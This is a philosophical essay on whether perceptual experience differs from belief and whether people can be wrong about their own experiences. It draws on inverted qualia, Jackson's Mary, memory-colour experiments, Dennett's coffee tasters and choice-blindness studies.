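Philosophers have looked for a more extreme case, in which every belief stays the same while the colour qualities differ. John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the same idea that a marigold produced in another's. Neither man could find this out, because each would use colour names as everyone else did.

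Suppose that the walker has a friend whose colour experiences have been inverted since birth. When they look at the red evening sky, the friend has the kind of experience that the walker has when looking at grass. The friend learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, and applies it to the same things as the walker. Both correctly believe that the sky is red. If this is possible, the qualities of their experiences are something more than what they believe about the sky.

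One objection is that human colour experience isn't symmetrical enough for the swap to go unnoticed. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between yellow and green. Dark blue still looks blue, but dark yellow looks brown, which most people regard as a different colour. If someone's blues and yellows were swapped, then as a blue cloth grew darker, she would have the experiences other people have when yellow turns to brown. She would presumably report a change of colour where they saw only a deeper blue.

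Sydney Shoemaker, among others, has answered that we could imagine creatures whose colour experience is symmetrical, even if ours is not. This supports an argument about what is possible in principle, though it shows little about the friend. A more modest reply is that the contrast with belief does not require an undetectable inversion. The friend might make a few odd remarks about dark colours and still share the walker's belief about the sky. The asymmetries do not prevent the same belief from accompanying different qualities, which is all the contrast requires.

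Functionalists may also deny that the friend's experience differs from the walker's if the two experiences have the same causes and effects. The two women share a belief only if "red" in their belief refers to a colour that is a public property of things. If the walker instead believes that the sky has *this* quality, and thinks of the quality by means of her own experience, her friend does not share that belief. The Müller-Lyer lines are better evidence that experiences differ from beliefs than the case of the two women, because nobody has to imagine the lines.

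The zombie twin that Tye describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a still more extreme case. It experiences nothing but has all of Tye's beliefs and desires, provided that these are functional states. Some philosophers would deny that it has any beliefs. John Searle, for instance, holds that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious, which rules out beliefs in a creature that can never be conscious. The example is therefore a poor way to persuade anyone that belief and experience are separable, since it works only for people who already think that belief is possible without consciousness.

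### What Mary did not believe

Frank Jackson's Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, also seems to show that belief and experience are separate, because she has beliefs about red without the experience of it. She believes that ripe tomatoes are red, that red light has a long wavelength, that people who see red tend to say certain things, and every other truth about red that anyone could write down for her. When she sees a red rose, she exclaims, "So, that is what it is like to experience red."

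Physicalists have two well-known replies, which are usually discussed for what they imply about physicalism. They also disagree about whether Mary gained a belief.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow hold that Mary gained only abilities: she can now recognize red things by sight, imagine red, and remember seeing it. On this account, she had all the beliefs while she was in the room but none of the experience, so her case is a pure example of the difference between them. But Tye points out that while Mary looks at the rose, she knows what it is like to see its exact shade, red-17, yet she cannot recognize that shade the next day or imagine it. Knowing what it is like to see red-17 therefore cannot consist in having those abilities.

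According to the other reply, Mary gained a new concept. Someone may believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was, although "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same man. Similarly, Mary already knew about the experience of red under its scientific description, and she can now think about it in a way that only people who have had the experience can. Her exclamation expresses a new belief about a property she already knew about. If so, while in her room she had every belief about red that a person could acquire from black-and-white books, but not every belief about red.

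This reply makes Mary a less clear example, but it does not show that her experience is a belief. Suppose her captors take her back to the room and switch off the lights. She no longer sees red, but she can still believe that *that* is what it is like to see it. An experience may be necessary for acquiring a belief without being that belief, much as a visit to Venice may be necessary for remembering Venice.

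### Perceiving as acquiring beliefs

Some philosophers accept all these examples and still think that perception is a form of belief. D. M. Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), held that to perceive is to acquire beliefs, true or false, about one's body and surroundings through the senses. George Pitcher defended a similar theory in *A Theory of Perception* (1971). One attraction of this view is that animals have senses because they need to find out about things, and the walker does find out that the sky is red when she looks up. The view also makes perception less mysterious for a physicalist, who only has to explain how a brain can acquire beliefs.

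The Müller-Lyer illusion seems to refute the view that perceiving is acquiring beliefs. Someone who has measured the lines and found them equal does not come to believe they are unequal when she looks again, but they still look unequal. Armstrong and Pitcher answered that she acquires an *inclination* to believe the lines are unequal, which her knowledge keeps from becoming a belief. If she forgot the measurement, she would believe they were unequal.

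This answer avoids the contradiction that would follow if the look were a full belief, because a person can be inclined to believe something she knows is false. But perhaps not everyone who sees the illusion has this inclination. A psychologist who has drawn the figure thousands of times may feel no temptation to think the lines differ, even though they look as unequal to her as to a beginner. Armstrong could reply that she need not feel tempted, as long as she *would* believe the lines were unequal if she did not know better. But we then need to say what about her now makes this true, and the natural answer is that the lines look unequal to her. Price made a similar point about the setting sun.

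Armstrong would reply that some state of her brain makes it true, and that we have no reason to describe this state as anything more than the beginning of a belief. The illusion alone cannot rule that out, but it does show that a look is not an ordinary belief, which a person gives up when she accepts evidence against it. If the look is an inclination to believe, it is one that no evidence weakens, that may never lead to a belief, and that the person may not feel as a pull towards believing anything. Describing the look in terms of belief therefore does rather little to explain it.

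The blind neighbour who hears people talking about the sunset is a further problem for the belief theorist. She and the walker acquire the same belief about the sky. The theorist can point out that the walker gets hers through her eyes, along with many other beliefs about the position and brightness of every patch of cloud. But a friend could describe the clouds to the neighbour patch by patch, and it is hard to believe that the sky would then look red to her.

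### The grey banana

In these examples beliefs and experiences vary independently, but some psychologists think that they often do not, and that what people know about an object can change the colour it appears to have. The best-known evidence comes from *Memory modulates color appearance* (Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues, 2006). In that study, 14 observers saw photographs of seven kinds of fruit on a grey background and adjusted the colour of each fruit until it looked grey. They went past true grey. For example, a banana that was actually grey still looked yellowish to them, so they made it slightly blue. With plain discs and patches of random noise, which have no typical colour, their settings did not differ significantly from neutral grey.

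Hansen and colleagues measured how far each observer overshot the grey she had chosen for the plain stimuli, and divided this by the distance from that grey to the fruit's typical colour. The average was 8.23 per cent, ranging from 4 to 13 per cent across the fruits. The effect was three to five times the smallest difference that people can detect, and all 14 observers erred in the same direction. Hansen and colleagues concluded that memory directly alters the sensation of colour.

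Ten years later, Firestone and Scholl had counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that claimed thought or desire influences perception in this way. These included reports that heavy backpacks make hills look steeper and that people who recall their bad deeds see the world as darker. Firestone and Scholl argued that none was convincing. In many of these experiments, people may have changed their judgements or answers while what they saw stayed the same.

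The banana is a stronger case than the backpacks, as Firestone accepts. But Valenti and Firestone, in *Finding the “odd one out”* (2019), give several reasons to doubt that a grey banana looks yellow. One is the size of the effect, which a follow-up study put at 22 per cent for photographs of bananas. This implies that a grey banana should look about a fifth as colourful as a real one, but to most people it just looks grey. Another is that "grey" covers a range of shades, from warmer to cooler. Observers who want to be sure of removing every trace of yellow might go a little too far towards blue, however the banana looks to them.

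Valenti and Firestone therefore devised a test in which nobody had to decide what counts as grey. They used four pictures from Witzel's *An Easy Way to Show Memory Color Effects*. These showed a disc and a banana in grey, and the same two in the bluish shade that people tend to choose when they try to make a banana grey. In Witzel's experiment, people asked which banana was grey picked the bluish one more often. Valenti and Firestone instead showed three of the pictures at a time and asked which was a different colour from the other two. One set was a grey disc, a bluish disc and a bluish banana. If knowledge makes the bluish banana look grey, it will match the grey disc, and the bluish disc will stand out. If people see the colours as they are, the grey disc will stand out.

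Of the 148 people who answered consistently, 68.9 per cent chose the grey disc and 1.4 per cent chose the bluish disc. The others picked the banana, perhaps because it was the odd shape. Results from the other sets of pictures also favoured accurate colour vision. In a second experiment, participants had to remember where the bananas had been, which ensured that they had noticed them. This time, 73.9 per cent chose the grey disc and 2.5 per cent chose the bluish one. Even if memory had shifted the banana only halfway to grey, participants should have chosen the two discs about equally often. These results are strong evidence against the effect that Witzel's pictures were supposed to produce, although they do not show that memory never affects how colours look.

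Later researchers have mostly looked for the effect where vision is poor. In *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026) used the 2006 method with 12 participants, who adjusted the colour of fruits and vegetables either in the centre of their vision or 10 degrees to the side. The effect was around zero or negative in the centre but positive at the side, and a second experiment with five participants gave the same pattern. Metzger and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which the brain averages the sensed and expected colours, giving more weight to whichever is less variable. If *s* is the variance of the sensed colour and *p* that of the expected colour, the expected colour gets a weight of *s*/(*s* + *p*). For example, if *p* is nine times *s* in central vision, the weight is a tenth. If *s* is three times as large at the side and *p*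 is unchanged, the weight rises to a quarter.

The model fits the data, but caution might also explain them. Valenti and Firestone had suggested that observers overshoot further when they find it harder to tell a tinted grey from a pure one, and colours are harder to tell apart at the edge of vision. A third experiment, in which 20 people compared central and peripheral pictures of the same object, also found a larger effect for the peripheral pictures. However, a close repetition of the original method found no effect in the centre of vision, where Hansen and colleagues had found one in every observer.

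Dim light seems to produce a more dramatic effect. Cohen, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, showed people grey posters of very familiar things, and many of the posters looked coloured to them in near-darkness. Young (2026), in *Does what you know affect what you see?*, describes the full study, in which 15 students saw 16 images, including the Facebook logo and the Incredible Hulk. They consistently reported the familiar colours in dim light and no colours in bright light. When the experimenters covered most of each poster and told the students what it showed, the students saw no colour even in dim light.

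If the students had only been guessing from what they knew, they could have guessed just as well when the posters were covered, so it is more likely that the colours really did appear to them. The order of the tests weakens this comparison a little, because the students had already seen all the posters in bright light before they saw them covered, and could have learned that the posters were grey.

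Other evidence is less direct. In *The role of memory color in visual attention*, Cutler, Rivest and Cavanagh (2024) asked people to spot a change between pictures. People found familiar objects more quickly when the colours were unnatural. But a blue banana may attract attention because it is odd, whether or not memory has altered how its blue looks. Metzger and colleagues also mention a brain-imaging study in which researchers could predict an object's typical colour from activity in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, when people saw the object only in grey. That suggests that information about the typical colour reaches the visual system, but it doesn't show what the object looked like to them.

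If the effect is real, at least in poor light, it would be harder to vary belief while keeping experience fixed. Experience and belief would still be different things, since one could not influence the other if they were the same. The belief that influences the experience is also a general one, that bananas are yellow. An observer in the 2006 experiment could know that the banana on the screen was grey, and if it still looked yellowish to her, it looked different from how she believed it to be. The covered posters also suggest that the two differ. The students knew that they were looking at part of the Hulk, but it did not look green to them until they could see enough of him.

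### Anger about a burglary

Some mental states are described with a "that" clause but also involve a feeling. For example, a man comes home, finds the back door broken and the drawers on the floor, and is angry that someone has burgled his house. Tye divides this anger into an experience with qualia and a judgement without them, and he divides seeing that the computer is missing in the same way.

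The computer is the easier case. The man sees a desk with a clean rectangle in the dust. A visitor who had never been in the room could have had almost exactly the same visual experience without seeing that anything was missing. The difference is the man's belief that a computer used to be there, which he could have acquired from a phone call.

His anger also seems to involve a belief and a feeling that can occur separately. A year later he still believes that someone burgled his house, but the belief no longer makes his face hot. If he learns that his brother broke the door while looking for a spare key, he gives up the belief at once, but his heart may keep pounding for several minutes. The walker's fear that the red sky means smoke could divide in the same way, into a tightness in her stomach and the thought that something may be burning. Her hope that the colour will last may also have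 a feeling. Tye notes that strong desires often come with a sense of being pulled or tugged, though many desires don't.

The difficulty is to say how the parts belong together. The man might be angry about the burglary and a parking fine at the same time, with one pounding heart between them. We could assign the feeling to whichever judgement caused it, but both may have contributed. The anger also seems to the man himself to be directed at what the burglars did, rather than to be a hot face accompanied by an opinion about them. Tye can reply that people rarely notice where one part of a complex state ends and another begins, just as few drinkers can tell how much of a wine's taste is its smell. That may be so, but the pounding that outlasts the belief is weaker evidence for his division than it looks, because a man whose heart is still racing after his brother has explained about the key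 may no longer be angry.

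## Whether a person can be wrong about how things seem

The man whose heart is still pounding after his brother explains about the key may mistakenly believe that he is still angry. It is harder to see how anyone could be mistaken about having a headache. But if a woman could believe that her head ached when it did not, the belief and the headache would have to be different states.

### A pain, a belief and a statement

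What a person says about an experience can be false even if what she believes about it is true. A woman who correctly believes that her head aches might tell her guests that she feels fine, and a man who is still learning English might say "itch" when he means "ache".

Statements also take time to make. D. M. Armstrong pointed out in 1963 that someone who begins to say "I am in pain now" cannot be certain that the pain will last until the end of the sentence. By then she has to rely on memory for how she felt at the beginning. This is a good reason to think that spoken reports of pain can be false. But she can believe that she is in pain without saying anything, so Armstrong needed a separate argument to show that beliefs about pain can be false.

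A belief is *infallible* if nobody could have it and be wrong. Armstrong called this "incorrigible", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers have not used these words consistently. An experience is *self-intimating* if nobody could have it without being aware of it. A woman's head may go on aching during an exciting film after she has stopped noticing it. If so, headaches are not self-intimating, but beliefs about them could still be infallible, because she has no belief about her head at that moment.

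### Why the belief might be infallible

Price could doubt that his tomato was real, because a piece of wax might look the same, but the woman cannot doubt her headache in this way, because if her head feels as though it aches, it does ache.

This rules out a fake pain that feels just like a real one, but not a false belief that one is in pain. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, blames the confusion on the epistemic and phenomenal uses of "appears". A line may appear longer to me in the phenomenal use, but my conclusion that it does is only a judgement about my experience. People who look at a perfect cross after hearing that it may produce an illusion can hesitate over whether one arm looks longer and then change their minds.

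A few thoughts, such as "I am thinking," are true whenever someone thinks them. Schwitzgebel replies that this kind of infallibility is easy to achieve, since anyone who signals "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore is also bound to be right. The thinker need not be good at observing her mind, just as the signaller need not be good at observing flags. "I am in pain" is not a thought of this kind, because thinking it does not make it true.

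A better argument is that some beliefs about experience contain the experience. The woman attends to her headache and thinks "I feel *this*", where "this" stands for the ache itself. Without the ache she could not have had that belief, so she could not have had it falsely. Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends the view that we know the qualities of our experiences by being acquainted with them. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, says that Gertler, David Chalmers, Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel all hold that an experience can literally be part of a belief about it. Even if they are right, the argument rules out error in very few beliefs. The woman could still be wrong if she adds that the feeling is a throb, or that it is worse than an hour ago.

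### Armstrong's scanner and Shoemaker's reply

Armstrong's main argument borrows a principle from David Hume, that if two things are distinct, we can always conceive of either existing without the other. Barz sets it out roughly as follows:

1. If two things have no parts in common, either could exist without the other.
2. A belief about an experience has no parts in common with that experience.
3. So the belief could exist without the experience, and the experience without the belief.

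Nobody can have sunburn without the sun, but only because we don't call a skin condition "sunburn" unless the sun caused it. A lamp could have left the skin in exactly the same condition, so sunburn is not a counterexample to the opening premise. Frank Jackson objected that a husband is distinct from his wife, although nobody can be a husband without having a wife. Barz similarly replies that Prince Philip could have existed even if Queen Elizabeth had never been born, though he would not have been her husband.

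David Lewis saw that infallibility might be true by definition, just as it is true by definition that sunburn comes from the sun. Perhaps we would not call any state "the belief that one is in pain" unless pain accompanied it. The brain state that usually counts as the belief could still occur without pain, but it would not count as the belief then. This saves infallibility but makes it much less interesting, because a woman in that brain state might still say that her head ached and look for aspirin when nothing hurt.

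The premise about parts is more doubtful. Gertler and Chalmers deny it for the beliefs that they think contain an experience, so Armstrong's argument gives them no reason to change their minds. The argument is stronger for the ordinary belief that one's head aches, which a person might keep for a moment after the pain stops.

Armstrong thought of introspection as the brain scanning itself, a process that can malfunction. *Introspection and Distinctness* contrasts this theory with Sydney Shoemaker's, which denied that introspective beliefs are distinct from the states they are about. Shoemaker asked whether someone could be "self-blind", that is, rational and able to understand what pain is, but able to discover her own pains only by watching her behavior, as other people do. When her head ached, she would presumably want the ache to stop, take an aspirin and tell her doctor where it hurt.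 It is then hard to say what she doesn't know about her pain. Shoemaker concluded that for a rational person with the right concepts, being in pain includes believing that she is in pain.

Shoemaker's position lies between infallibility and Armstrong's scanner. He denied that the belief that one is in pain is a separate product that could fail to appear while everything else worked normally, but he allowed that creatures that lack the concepts or are not rational could have pains without such beliefs. His argument goes from the pain to the belief, so it supports a limited form of self-intimation but does not show that everyone who believes she is in pain is right. Daniel Stoljar has suggested a weaker connection, on which reason *requires* a person in pain to believe that she is. People do not always believe what reason requires, so his suggestion is compatible with Armstrong's conclusion.

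Armstrong's conclusion is modest, however, because a false belief about a headache might be possible without ever occurring. It would help to know how such a mistake could happen.

### Two operations on someone's colours

In "Quining Qualia", Dennett describes several imaginary cases in which people might be wrong about their own qualia. Before these, he imagines a machine that feeds one man's visual experience into his neighbour's brain. The neighbour closes his eyes and correctly reports what the man is looking at, except that he finds the sky yellow and the grass red, which seems to prove that the two men's colour experiences differ. Then a technician turns the plug upside down, and the neighbour reports a blue sky and green grass. The technician can decide which way up the plug should go only by checking which position makes the men's reports agree, and their reports already agreed before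 anyone built the machine.

Other philosophers had hoped to avoid this difficulty by imagining the change within a single person. She wakes up one morning and the grass looks red to her and the sky looks yellow. Nobody else has noticed anything, so the change must be in her, and it seems that she can tell just by looking that her colour qualia have switched.

Dennett points out that a surgeon could produce this result in two ways. He could cross some connections early in the visual system, perhaps in the optic nerve, so that the grass looked different to her. Or he could leave vision alone and alter the memory links she uses to compare colours now with colours she saw before. The grass would look as it always had, but she would misremember how it used to look. Either way, she would wake up shouting that the grass was red, and she could not tell from her experience which operation she had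 had. Dennett concludes that, without outside help, she knows no more about her own qualia than about anyone else's.

The memory operation does give her a false belief about her experience. She introspects as carefully as she can and concludes that the grass looks different from yesterday, although it looks the same. She may also be wrong about how it looks *now*. She believes it looks red, which is false if "looks red" means looking the way tomatoes used to look to her. We have to remember earlier experiences to classify a present one, so a mistake about the past can cause a mistake about the present.

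She can still believe that the grass looks *this* way and that it looks different from the sky, and neither operation makes these beliefs false. So Dennett's comparison with other people goes too far, since she cannot attend to how the grass looks to her neighbour.

### Chase and Sanborn

In Dennett's next case, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House, and their job is to make sure that its flavour never changes. Both loved the coffee when they joined but no longer like it. Chase says that it tastes just as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated coffee drinker. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but that the coffee no longer tastes as it used to because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery. The other tasters agree that the coffee has not changed.

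| Possibility | Chase | Sanborn |
|---|---|---|
| He is right | The taste is the same and his standards have changed | The taste has changed and his standards are the same |
| He is wrong | The taste has changed too gradually for him to notice, and his standards are the same | The taste is the same, his standards have changed, and he misremembers how the coffee used to taste |
| He is partly right | Both have changed | Both have changed |

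Sanborn's mistake would be like that of a man who goes back to his old school and finds the desks much smaller than he remembers. His standard for what counts as large has changed because he has grown.

Each man can tell by introspection that he used to like the coffee and no longer does, but he would need other evidence to find out why. If Chase cannot recognize coffees in a blind tasting a few minutes after first trying them, we have little reason to trust his memory over six years. If he does very well and also knows a lot about styles of coffee, his account becomes more believable. If physiologists found something abnormal early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, that would support Sanborn's account.

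What Chase says and does depends on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste, so behavioural tests like these measure the two together. They work best when one has changed a great deal and the other hardly at all. They may be unable to distinguish a constant taste from one that has changed slightly.

Dennett also doubts that physiology could always settle whether a person is right about how things seem to him. He imagines that surgeons rearrange Chase's taste connections so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test as he did before. Physiologists discover that he adapted through a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, and he now remembers it as having always tasted that way. Or perhaps the comparison takes place before the taste arises, and restores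 the old taste. Dennett thinks we couldn't tell which is true even from a complete account of the nerves. We couldn't rely on Chase's word either, since we turned to physiology to check it.

This is less convincing if a taste is a particular kind of brain activity. Scientists could study people with ordinary memories, find out what happens in their brains when sugar tastes sweet, and then look for the same activity in Chase. Dennett anticipates this. He says scientists may use "qualia" for whatever they find, but Chase would then need an expert to tell him about his own qualia, just as he might need a thermometer to find out whether he was running a fever or only felt feverish. This is a good objection to the idea that we directly apprehend whether our qualia have changed over the years, but the comparison with a thermometer assumes that there is a fact about whether they have.

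### A hidden fact or no fact

Chase's wife tells him that the coffee cannot taste the same, because disliking it changes the experience. Dennett makes a similar point about beer, which people call an acquired taste. An experienced drinker may insist that he never learned to like the taste of his first sip, because beer no longer tastes like that to him. If our reactions partly determine how things taste, a taste is not an intrinsic property of an experience.

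Dennett, who hates cauliflower, also imagines a pill that is supposed to make him enjoy it without changing its taste. After taking the pill he loves cauliflower, but he cannot say whether the taste has changed. It is sort of the same, since cauliflower has not begun to taste like chocolate cake, but the experience is so different that he hesitates to call it the same taste. He sees no reason to think that there must be a right answer. In experiments, people who wore spectacles that turned the world upside down adapted after several days. Dennett thinks it would be naive to insist that either their visual field must have turned back over or the rest of their mind must have turned upside down to match.

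Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, describe "Quining Qualia" as an argument that we cannot decide between an explanation that uses qualia and one that doesn't, because both fit the same introspective data. Dennett thinks this favours the explanation without qualia. His critics object that he begs the question.

They have a point. Nobody will ever know whether a certain oak had an odd or even number of leaves on a particular summer afternoon in 1500, but it had one or the other. Dennett could reply that the evidence about the oak has disappeared, whereas we could know everything about Chase's nerves and still have no answer. That is a good reply to someone who thinks all facts are physical and can find nothing in the nerves that could be the taste. A dualist would say that facts about the taste aren't physical, so knowing everything about the nerves needn't reveal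 them.

Another, less dramatic explanation of Chase's difficulty is that "the same taste" is vague. The coffee tastes different to him if a taste includes how pleasant it is, but it may taste the same if it doesn't. People could likewise disagree about whether a house is still the same house after its owner has replaced all the walls, without doubting that there is a house. Dennett's stories are good evidence that memory can mislead us about old experiences and that people have no settled idea of what counts as the same taste, but neither point rules out a fact about how the coffee tastes to Chase now.

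Dennett says people often reply by insisting, "I know how it is with me right now." He asks what follows from this supposed knowledge. If Chase can't use it to work out whether the taste or his standards have changed, there seems little point in claiming it. Dennett recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by putting his hand on top of his head.

Knowledge of present experience need not be so empty. The walker can know that the sky looks redder to her near the horizon than overhead, and decide to point her camera lower, without remembering how anything looked six years ago. But this more definite belief could be false, since she might misjudge a faint difference between two patches of sky. Those who want to know something worth knowing about their present experience have to give up the guarantee that they are right. C. I. Lewis had accepted much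 the same trade-off when he denied that merely having a quale is knowledge. Dennett allows us a limited authority of this kind, "something better than sheer guessing", though only about properties such as a state's power to make us think we recognize it.

*Dennett on Qualia and Consciousness* (1997), a critique of Dennett's views, defends qualia while accepting that we can be wrong about them. Dennett had ridiculed this combination as belief in the "objectively subjective", meaning ways things seem to you even if they do not seem to seem that way. According to the critique, the combination does not require this, only that things may not seem to us the way we *judge* that they seem. This assumes that seeming is more than judging, which Dennett denies.

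### Switching the jam

A false statement about an experience is not always evidence of a false belief. Dennett mentions a patient who could not name the colours he saw. He gave the wrong names, never answered "I don't know", and was unaware that anything was wrong. But he could match and sort colours without error, as if they looked normal to him.

We should be just as careful about an experiment that sounds like a test of Chase. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, and recruited 180 shoppers. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated them, and chose a favourite from each pair. The shoppers were then asked to sample each favourite again and explain why it was better. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. For one of the two pairs, the experimenter had secretly turned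 both jars over, so the shopper was now sampling the jam or tea she had rejected.

Only 14.4 per cent of the shoppers noticed the switched jam at once, and 13.8 per cent the switched tea. A few more said afterwards that they had noticed. Others remarked that the sample was stronger or sweeter this time, without realizing it was a different one. Even when Hall and colleagues counted all of these as detections, shoppers detected only about a third of the switches. They detected less than half even for the most dissimilar pairs, which were cinnamon-apple versus grapefruit jam and mango versus aniseed-flavoured tea.

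Shoppers who didn't report a switch do not seem to have kept quiet out of politeness. The experimenters told them about the trick before giving them a last chance to say they had suspected it, which should have encouraged them to over-report. Many were astonished. The samples were also distinguishable, with average ratings of 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a scale from 1 to 10 for how easy they were to tell apart. Half the shoppers expected to take their favourite home as a gift, but they were no better at noticing the switches. With tea they were worse, detecting 19.6 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent among the others.

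The shoppers who missed the switch had a false belief about the jar, since they thought they were sampling the jam they had chosen. A woman with grapefruit jam in her mouth might have been right that it tasted bitter but failed to compare it with what she had tasted a minute earlier. Or she might have expected cinnamon and apple, and that expectation might have changed how the jam tasted. Hall and colleagues mention earlier research in which a cherry drink coloured orange tasted of orange. If her expectation had a similar effect, she would have been right about the taste even though it was not the jam she had chosen. The study does give us a reason to be suspicious of Chase's comparison, since the tastes he is comparing are six years apart, but unlike the shoppers, he was paid to check that the flavour stayed the same.

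### A line that people said they had not seen

People may also say too little about what they see. In a famous experiment, viewers count basketball passes, and about half fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness* and have usually concluded that those viewers did not experience the gorilla. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this conclusion in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025).

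In one of these, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people whose answers counted, 107 said they had not noticed anything unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked them to guess whether it was on the left or the right. If they had seen nothing, about half should have guessed correctly, but 63.6 per cent did.

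Some participants in the other experiments were shown no extra object, which allowed the researchers to measure how cautious people were. In the last experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the screen while, for some of them, an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. Of those shown a shape, 71 per cent said they had noticed something, compared with about 7 per cent of those shown none. People were therefore about four times as likely to deny noticing a shape that was there as to report one that wasn't.

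*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* uses a standard measure of this caution. If *H* is the proportion who say "yes" when there is a shape, and *F* the proportion who say "yes" when there is none, then caution is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. Here *z*(*H*) is about 0.55 and *z*(*F*) about −1.45, so *c* is 0.45. It would be zero if people leaned neither towards "yes" nor towards "no". The difference *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is 2.0, measures how well they could tell whether there was a shape. As the paper explains, this second measure does not depend on how cautious they were.

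The researchers suggest that many of those who said "no" had faintly seen something and answered cautiously. That would be a poor report of an experience rather than a false belief about one, especially as the question was whether they had noticed anything *unusual*. A reviewer of the paper thought that the results justified only a small correction to the rate of inattentional blindness. Of the 107 people who said "no" in the red-line experiment, 68 guessed the right side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 of the 68 were right by luck, only 29 had any information about the line, and the rate falls from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. Nartker and colleagues reply that this calculation treats seeing as all or nothing, when people may see something more or less clearly.

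Alternatively, these people may have seen nothing, and unconscious information may have guided their guesses. The researchers allow for this and call their own interpretation tentative. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, also asks whether people in such experiments fail to experience the object or only fail to remember it.

Better evidence of a false belief would come from people who saw the line but were *sure* they had not. In one of the experiments, 204 people said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing unusual, yet as a group they located the line slightly better than chance. But 18 of them said they were also highly confident about which side it was on, and 14 of those were right. The reviewer suspected that these 18 had misread the questions, and that without them the effect would probably disappear. Nartker and colleagues had argued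 that the two answers are consistent, since someone can be sure she saw nothing and also sure that if anything was there, it was on the left. Still, a result that may depend on 18 people answering questions online is weak evidence that anyone had a false belief about her experience.

### The edge of vision

Schwitzgebel makes a stronger case with a much simpler exercise. He asks people to look at a desk and say how much of it they experience clearly at any one moment. Most say a fairly large area, perhaps a square foot. He then asks them to keep their eyes on one point, or let their gaze wander, while they attend to how things look away from where they are looking. Most conclude, to their surprise, that their experience is clear only in a tiny area and becomes much hazier a few degrees from the centre.

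In a similar demonstration from Dennett, a person looks straight ahead, holds a playing card out to one side at arm's length and slowly brings it towards the middle. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card has to be before they can tell whether it is a jack or a queen. As Schwitzgebel admits, this tests only what they can see, and the brain might fill in experience with detail that the eyes do not provide. His own exercise is about experience. He thinks people go wrong because they check each part of the desk by looking at it. The stapler is clear when they look at the stapler, and the pen is clear when they look at the pen, so they conclude that both are clear at once.

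These people change their minds about what their experience is like, not just about how to describe it, and they do not have to remember a cup of coffee from years ago. If visual experience is clear only in the middle, they were wrong before the exercise, and if it is clear over a wide area, they were wrong after it. Their earlier and later opinions could both be right if their experience itself changed when they attended to it differently. But they would then be wrong to think that the earlier opinion had been a mistake, so they would still have a false belief, though about a past experience.

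Schwitzgebel's other examples are less clear. His wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger and finds none, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He may feel angry and falsely believe that he doesn't, or he may be angry without feeling it, in which case he is wrong about his mood but right about his experience. At a seminar in 2002, philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any mental images and emotions that go with it. Seventeen of them voted that it does and eight disagreed. Schwitzgebel infers that some of them were badly wrong about experiences they have all the time, unless the two groups' minds are very different. They may also have understood the question differently, because it is unclear what counts as "a feel".

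He grants that it would be hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about a bright red object in the middle of one's vision, but he thinks that judging introspection by these cases alone "rigs the game". We can confuse a mild pain with an itch, and a football player can sincerely deny that he is hurt. But the player may be too busy to feel any pain, and he is wrong only if his leg already hurts when he says it doesn't.

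## Whether seeming is a kind of judging

The football player is wrong about his leg only if its hurting is distinct from his judging that it hurts. Dennett denies that we can separate seeming from judging. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he discusses a figure in which a few red lines make a ring look pink, although there is no pink on the page. Otto, an imaginary critic, accepts this but insists that there really seems to be a pink ring, and that he doesn't merely think there is one. Dennett replies that "there is no such phenomenon as really seeming" over and above judging that something is the case.

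This reply threatens both contrasts with belief. Otto had distinguished the ring's seeming pink from his opinion that it seems pink, which is a belief about his experience. Dennett says there is no difference, because the ring's seeming pink is itself a judgement that something on the page is pink. On his view, the experience is therefore a kind of belief about the world rather than about Otto, and there is no further appearance for Otto's opinion to be right or wrong about.

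Dennett's best example is a room papered with hundreds of identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees almost at once that they are all Marilyns. Her eyes move only four or five times a second, so she has had time to look directly at only one or two, and her peripheral vision is too coarse to tell Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob. Yet the other portraits don't look like blobs to her. Dennett doubts that her brain copies one sharp picture across an inner image of the wall. He thinks it identifies one Marilyn, gets no sign that the rest are different, and concludes that they are more Marilyns. In his view, for the wall to seem covered in detailed portraits is just for her brain to reach that conclusion. This explains well why people overestimate how much they see clearly, as they did with Schwitzgebel's desk. It explains less about the one Marilyn she is looking at, because her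 eyes do supply that detail.

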